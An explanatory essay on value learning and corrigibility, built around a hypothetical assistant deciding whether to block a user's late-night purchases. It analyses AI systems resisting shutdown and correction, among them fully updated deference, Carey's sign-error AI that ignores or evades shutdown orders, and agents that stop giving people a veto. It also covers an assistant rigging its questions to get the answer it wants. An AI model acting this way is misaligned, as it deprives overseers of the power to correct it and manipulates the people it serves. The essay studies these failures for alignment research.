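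so the assistant would rather leave her alone. But it can also ask, at a cost of 1 for the interruption. If Ana answers truthfully, it will block the payments only when they are a bias, which is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

Now suppose the assistant can word the question so that she always answers "bias". As with the question at the doughnut counter, the result depends on how the assistant treats her answer. If the answer is only evidence, the assistant still does nothing and loses 1 by asking, so the trick is worth −1. If the answer defines the goal, the trick is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant has a reason to rig the question.

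Honest questions can still get wrong answers. If Ana answers correctly with probability q, asking her and doing what she says is worth

0.6 × q × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − q) × (−20) − 1 = 14q − 9

At q = 0.8 this comes to 2.2, and if q is below about 0.64, the question isn't worth asking. So to decide whether to ask, the assistant needs to know something about Ana's biases, namely how often she misjudges her own spending.

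### What asking cannot settle

Ana might say yes to help with "impulse buying" and no to a machine that "stops you spending your own money", though both phrases describe the same block. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the writer admits to wanting some things when they have a pleasant name and strongly opposing them when they have an unpleasant one.

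Suppose Ana says "bias" when the assistant asks in the morning and "value" when it asks at midnight. What it should conclude depends on how far it trusts each answer:

| Assumed reliability of her answers | Probability of bias after both answers | Value of blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% at both times | 60% | −2 |
| 90% in the morning, 60% at midnight | 90% | 7 |
| 60% in the morning, 90% at midnight | 20% | −14 |

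Ana gives the same two answers in every row. In the first row they cancel out, and in the other two they lead to opposite decisions. To choose a row, the assistant has to judge which of her answers was biased, but it was asking her because it didn't know how to judge that. It could ask her which answer to trust, but her reply could also depend on whether it asked in the morning or at midnight.

Meta-preferences can also conflict. Ana may wish she cared less about clothes, and also wish she felt less guilty about small pleasures. Suppose her taste for clothes has a weight of 3 and her wish to save has a weight of 2. If the first meta-preference halves the weight on clothes and the second halves the weight on saving, clothes outweigh saving by 1.5 to 1. But if the assistant ignores her wish to feel less guilty because it decides this is only an excuse for shopping, saving outweighs clothes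 by 2 to 1.5. Armstrong told AXRP that an agent could extend people's everyday preferences first and then fit them to their meta-preferences, or do the reverse, and that nobody yet knows which works better.

People's wishes about their own thinking can also be unwise. Someone might want to become completely certain that God exists before thinking about it any further, fail, and later be glad they failed because further reflection changed their mind. An assistant able to grant the wish would have prevented that reflection.

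All this assumes that Ana has an answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that such agents are uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether a utility function is the right way to represent the person. If Ana is like SuperReasoner, who knows everything about the cake and still has no settled ranking, asking her may create a preference she didn't have before.

### When an uncertain agent defers

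Researchers study agents that learn by asking in what they call assistance games. A person and an AI share one utility function, but only the person knows it, and the AI has to learn it from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses this set-up to ask when an AI would let people switch it off. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person veto it. If the action is worth U and being off is worth 0, the three options are worth

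act: E[U]

switch off: 0

propose: E[max(U, 0)]

The third is never smaller than the other two, because a rational person vetoes the action exactly when it would do harm. An AI that is uncertain about U therefore has a reason not to disable the off switch. Ana's assistant is in the same position, since proposing the block is worth 6, before any deduction for asking, while imposing it is worth −2.

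*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the result depends on how uncertain the AI is and how rational the person is. Suppose the assistant becomes 90% sure that the late-night spending is a bias. Blocking without asking is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If Ana's verdicts are right 80% of the time, proposing the block is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, even with no penalty for asking. The assistant stops giving her a veto because it is fairly sure of itself and considers her slightly unreliable. An agent that overestimates how biased people are would stop sooner.

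*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* tests the result by relaxing its assumptions. (CIRL is an older name for assistance games, and a corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off.) The original game lasts one round. In a version with 100 rounds and two possible actions, the agent proposes one action and the person tells it to switch off. The agent infers that this action is bad, but it stays on and waits because the other action might be good and 99 rounds remain. The result holds again if people have a third reply, "wait", because someone who says "off" when they could have said "wait" reveals that neither action is worth taking.

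A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but useless, so a sensible agent sometimes acts without asking. The essay points out that many of these failures are mild. The agents that don't switch off usually pause or gather information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected.

A commenter on the essay thought it put too much weight on rationality, because an irrational person causes little trouble if the agent knows exactly how they are irrational. The danger comes from a wrong model of how people's values lead to their actions, or from a prior that leaves out their real values. So deference depends partly on the agent's concept of bias.

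### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that uncertainty doesn't make an agent accept correction for long. Astral Codex Ten explains his argument with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against the first theory. If the AI guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want, which may score better than 50% by whichever theory is correct. With a million theories instead of two, a guess is far less likely to be right, so the case for switching off is much stronger.

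But the AI can also stay on, study people until it knows which theory is correct, and then act on that theory, which scores higher than switching off. In the example, it learns that people's favourite colour is red and fills the universe with red paperclips. Once the AI has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

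Designers might try to block this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the answer from people. That undermines its reason to defer to them. The AI should defer only if it thinks people know what is right and act on it, and in that case it can learn from their actions. If people's actions suit every remaining theory roughly equally well, a capable AI can probably find something that suits all the theories better.

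In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, objected that the argument assumed an AI that was certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. He thought an AI with a broader prior would keep asking permission wherever its actions might do harm. If its utility function ended up slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. Russell also rejected the complaint that learning values only moves the difficulty to the rule for learning them. He compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm is real progress over guessing the answer.

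Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but answered that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected that every rule anyone can currently write down would lead to something far from human values. The AI would let people correct its conclusions while it was learning, but not its rule for learning. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

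A broad prior may not be enough for bias, because it helps only if evidence can separate the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour doesn't separate a bias from a value without added assumptions. Suppose Ana's assistant has learned everything it can and still gives a 70% probability that her payments reflect a bias. Blocking them has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the assistant blocks them. Her protests don't change this, because it expected them on either reading. It gives the correct reading, that the payments reflect a value, a 30% probability and still has no reason to listen. Russell's reply is stronger where designers have included assumptions that make her protests informative, but then the result depends on getting those assumptions right.

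### When the agent's model contains an error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which one programming mistake removes the AI's incentive to defer to a person. The AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. A faulty AI therefore calculates that the risky option is worth at least 2 whatever the person says, and always takes it. In 5% of games the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting payoff of −50 lowers the average by 2.5. Since the payoff is never more than 2, the average is negative however well the person plays.

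Carey then tries several repairs that each let the person order a shutdown after the AI has chosen the risky option but before any harm occurs.

| What the designers add | What a faulty AI does | Best average result for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shutdown order that the AI may ignore | ignores it | below 0 |
| A shutdown order that the AI's code forces it to obey | shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the AI can avoid the place where the order works | avoids it | below 0 |
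| A large reward for shutting down | shuts down, but so does an AI without the fault | 0 |
| A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise expect, if avoiding the order costs a little | shuts down | above 0 |
| The same reward, if avoiding the order pays a little | avoids it | below 0 |

A wrong model of bias could have the same effect as the reversed sign, because an assistant that dismisses Ana's objections as bias could also dismiss her order to stop. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause the same kind of failure.

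He also shows why checking the AI's predictions may not reveal the error. Earlier researchers had proposed that an AI obey people for a trial period, then act independently only if its model had predicted their instructions well. Carey imagines an AI that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and uses one label for both. It predicts perfectly that people will choose that label, then carries out the bad action every time. Ana's assistant would also pass the trial if it treated "block this purchase" and "ask me again tomorrow" as the same instruction.

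Carey accepts that the earlier theorems hold when the AI's model is correct. He doubts that designers could make an AI uncertain about everything that might matter, because the calculations would be intractable and the shortcuts would contain mistakes. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and he thinks someone could design one within an assistance game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a step in this direction. It counts an off switch as working if an AI that waits for a person and is told "off" actually turns off, and it shows that a small set of utility functions is enough to make an AI corrigible in a one-round game. Designers could write this test without defining bias. A reliable switch would let Ana stop a bad assistant, but it wouldn't teach the assistant which of her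 purchases were mistakes.

### Extending a concept to new situations

Even if Ana and her assistant agree on what counts as a bias today, their definition may no longer fit if her life changes. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate the problem with death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with permanent unconsciousness and brain decay. Modern surgeons can stop a patient's heart and restart it, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest the surgeon for murder. Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering. He uses the term concept extrapolation for extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

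In his toy formalism, a model of the world has three parts:

M = (F, E, Q)

F is a set of features, E the set of environments that they describe, and Q a probability distribution over those environments. When an agent moves to a more detailed model with a distribution Q′, it translates each detailed environment e′ into an old one e and compares the two:

Q(e) = Σ Q′(e′), summed over every e′ that translates into e

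If this holds for every e, the new model only adds detail. For example, a model of identical atoms bouncing around can reproduce the old law that links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the atoms are of several kinds, the law holds only approximately, so the agent has both added detail and found an error in its old model.

Suppose Ana's late purchases used to be exactly the ones she regretted, and then she starts working nights (the shares are invented).

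| Kind of purchase | Share before | Share after | Block if "bias" means late? | Block if "bias" means regretted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daytime, not regretted | 80% | 50% | no | no |
| Late, regretted | 20% | 10% | yes | yes |
| Late, not regretted | 0% | 30% | yes | no |
| Daytime, regretted | 0% | 10% | no | yes |

Before the change, the two definitions agreed on everything she bought. Now they disagree on 40% of her purchases, and an assistant that had learned only the first definition would block her weekly groceries. The formalism can show that the old concept no longer fits, but not which new concept is right. Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast that he wasn't sure the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking.

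His method has the agent produce several candidate meanings once it notices that features which once varied together now vary separately. Unlabelled examples are enough to show this, so the agent needs no labels for the new situation. In his example, each image shows one handwritten digit above another, and the training set contains only a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, but any curve of any digit could be used to tell the two kinds of image apart. Once the agent sees a zero above a one, it has a reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features.

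The agent can then ask someone to choose between the candidates, but Armstrong considers this a stopgap for systems much less capable than people. He thinks getting the right meaning onto the list is harder than choosing from it. The agent could also act cautiously by adding up the logarithms of the candidates' scores, which favours options that do reasonably well on all of them. Suppose one option scores 10 on one candidate and 0.1 on another, while a second option scores 4 on both. The first has the higher average, 5.05, but its natural logarithms add up to 0 and the second's add up to about 2.8, so the cautious agent picks the second.

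Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a difficulty with such compromises. The world always contains something new, such as a longer Bitcoin blockchain. Under one candidate, Ana might want her savings to grow, and under another she might want this only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, after which she wants them to shrink. Beyond that length the two are exact opposites, so averaging them leaves the agent nothing to pursue. Armstrong answered that odd candidates come in pairs that average out to what she wanted before, such as one in which she stops caring about her savings and one in which she suddenly cares twice as much. Filan asked how an agent would know that those two were equally plausible. Armstrong appealed to simplicity, to the fact that other human values don't flip like this, and to people's own wish that theirs shouldn't. He acknowledged that using such wishes as evidence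 requires assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values.

The method has at least one measured result, from the video game CoinRun, in which a player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They then let another agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without giving it any information about rewards. Their algorithm produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two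 goals. For the other version, a person looked at a picture of each goal and chose the correct one. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent was barely better than one that kept moving right, so it probably got most of its coins by accident. A single choice by a person improved the score substantially, though the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. That agent had also practised on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward, which may explain part of its lead. The test covers one game, and independent checks are harder because the algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned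 AI. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that varying the coin's position during training also reduces the failure, but designers can do this only if they know in advance which features will stop occurring together after training.

The choice was easy because anyone can tell a picture of a coin from a picture of a wall. Ana's assistant would have to choose between "late", "regretted", and perhaps "more than she can afford". As with Tom's party, people who know all the facts might still disagree about which standard to use.

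### Helping with what people are trying to do

Paul Christiano distinguishes ambitious value learning, which looks for everything a person ultimately wants, from narrow value learning. A narrow value learner works out what someone is trying to do and what they value as a means to their goals, such as having money, understanding their situation or staying in control of their machines. It should do at least as well as a human helper and make improvements that people would reliably recognise as such. For example, it would find Ana a good coat when she is choosing one and correct her sums when she is making a budget.

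Christiano thinks this could go further than it seems, because people could use such assistants to think more clearly about what they want in the long run, and the assistants could remove errors from that thinking. An assistant doesn't need to know a person's deepest values to spot these errors, because they usually defeat the person's immediate purpose, as a wrong sum does in a budget.

In return, designers give up an agent that can pursue people's values in situations those people have never considered. Christiano acknowledges that a sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people do, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. The approach can also fail when the things people use to reach their goals stop being useful. Critics ask what happens if the dollar collapses and an assistant that has learned to value dollars sells everything its owner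 has to get more. Defenders reply that an uncertain assistant should keep its owner's options open, and could use a rough idea of the owner's ultimate goals without trying to maximise them.

The problem of identifying bias returns when a person's purposes conflict. Suppose Ana asks for a spending limit on Sunday morning, then asks to remove it at midnight on Tuesday. A narrow assistant that serves whatever she is doing now will remove the limit, which makes it useless. An assistant that keeps the limit has decided that Sunday's instruction was sounder. Ana could say in advance which instruction should win, but she might try to change that at midnight too.

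### Doing what people would approve of

Christiano also proposed an agent that chooses each action by predicting how its overseer would rate that action after thinking about it for a long time. The agent doesn't pursue an outcome of its own, so a mistake about Ana's values shouldn't lead it to make elaborate plans against her. If she would strongly disapprove of being locked out of her bank account, the agent won't lock her out, whatever it has concluded about her shopping.

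The agent's usefulness then depends on how well the overseer can judge its actions. Ana may give a low rating to a good plan she doesn't understand, or a high rating to a bad plan that looks good, like the hidden errors in the study by Lang and colleagues. Longer reflection would catch some of these mistakes, but someone must decide what the overseer gets to learn, who may try to persuade them, and when to stop. The same choices make it hard to say what a better-informed person would want.

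The same difficulty arises when an assistant relies on actual approval. Suppose Ana agrees to a block on late payments without realising that it will also stop the automatic purchase of a cheap train ticket to her mother's. Most people would say her consent was uninformed. To judge this, the assistant has to work out what she knew and whether the missing fact would have mattered to her. It can't mention everything, because nobody would read a list of every payment a block might affect. If it tells her about the ticket and she still agrees, it may also have to consider whether she agreed only because she was tired of its questions.

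Designers can make this much easier by limiting the assistant to small, reversible steps. If Ana can undo the block with one tap, little harm is done if the assistant is wrong about what she understood. That protection is missing when it helps her sell a house, because a sale is hard to undo.

### Following the norms of a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim of satisfying preferences. They argue that preferences are a poor representation of what people value, and that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people the AI affects would negotiate those standards. Human professionals already work in a similar way. An accountant doesn't need a theory of what makes a client's life go well, but does need to keep honest books, explain the risks and refuse to help with fraud.

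Under such norms, Ana's assistant could offer a spending limit but not impose one. It might have to tell her which payments a limit would stop, and wait a day before removing the limit on request. It could follow these rules without deciding whether her late-night shopping is a bias.

This gives up some of the benefit of tailoring help to one person. The one-day wait protects Ana from a bad purchase at midnight, but it delays someone who needs a flight to a funeral. The fairness of the standards depends on how they were negotiated, and people with more power may get rules that suit them. The assistant may also do nothing about a serious mistake that no rule covers.

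The norms still involve bias and knowledge. Rules about money and medicine depend on whether someone gave informed consent, was under undue pressure or was capable of deciding. Whoever wrote the one-day wait also assumed that people judge a purchase better after a night's sleep. But these questions are narrower than "what does Ana really value?", and people outside the assistant can help answer them. If the assistant wrongly decides that Ana understood the block, she can complain to someone who applies the same standard and can overrule it. An assistant bound by a role would have to accept the ruling, even if it attributed her complaint to bias.
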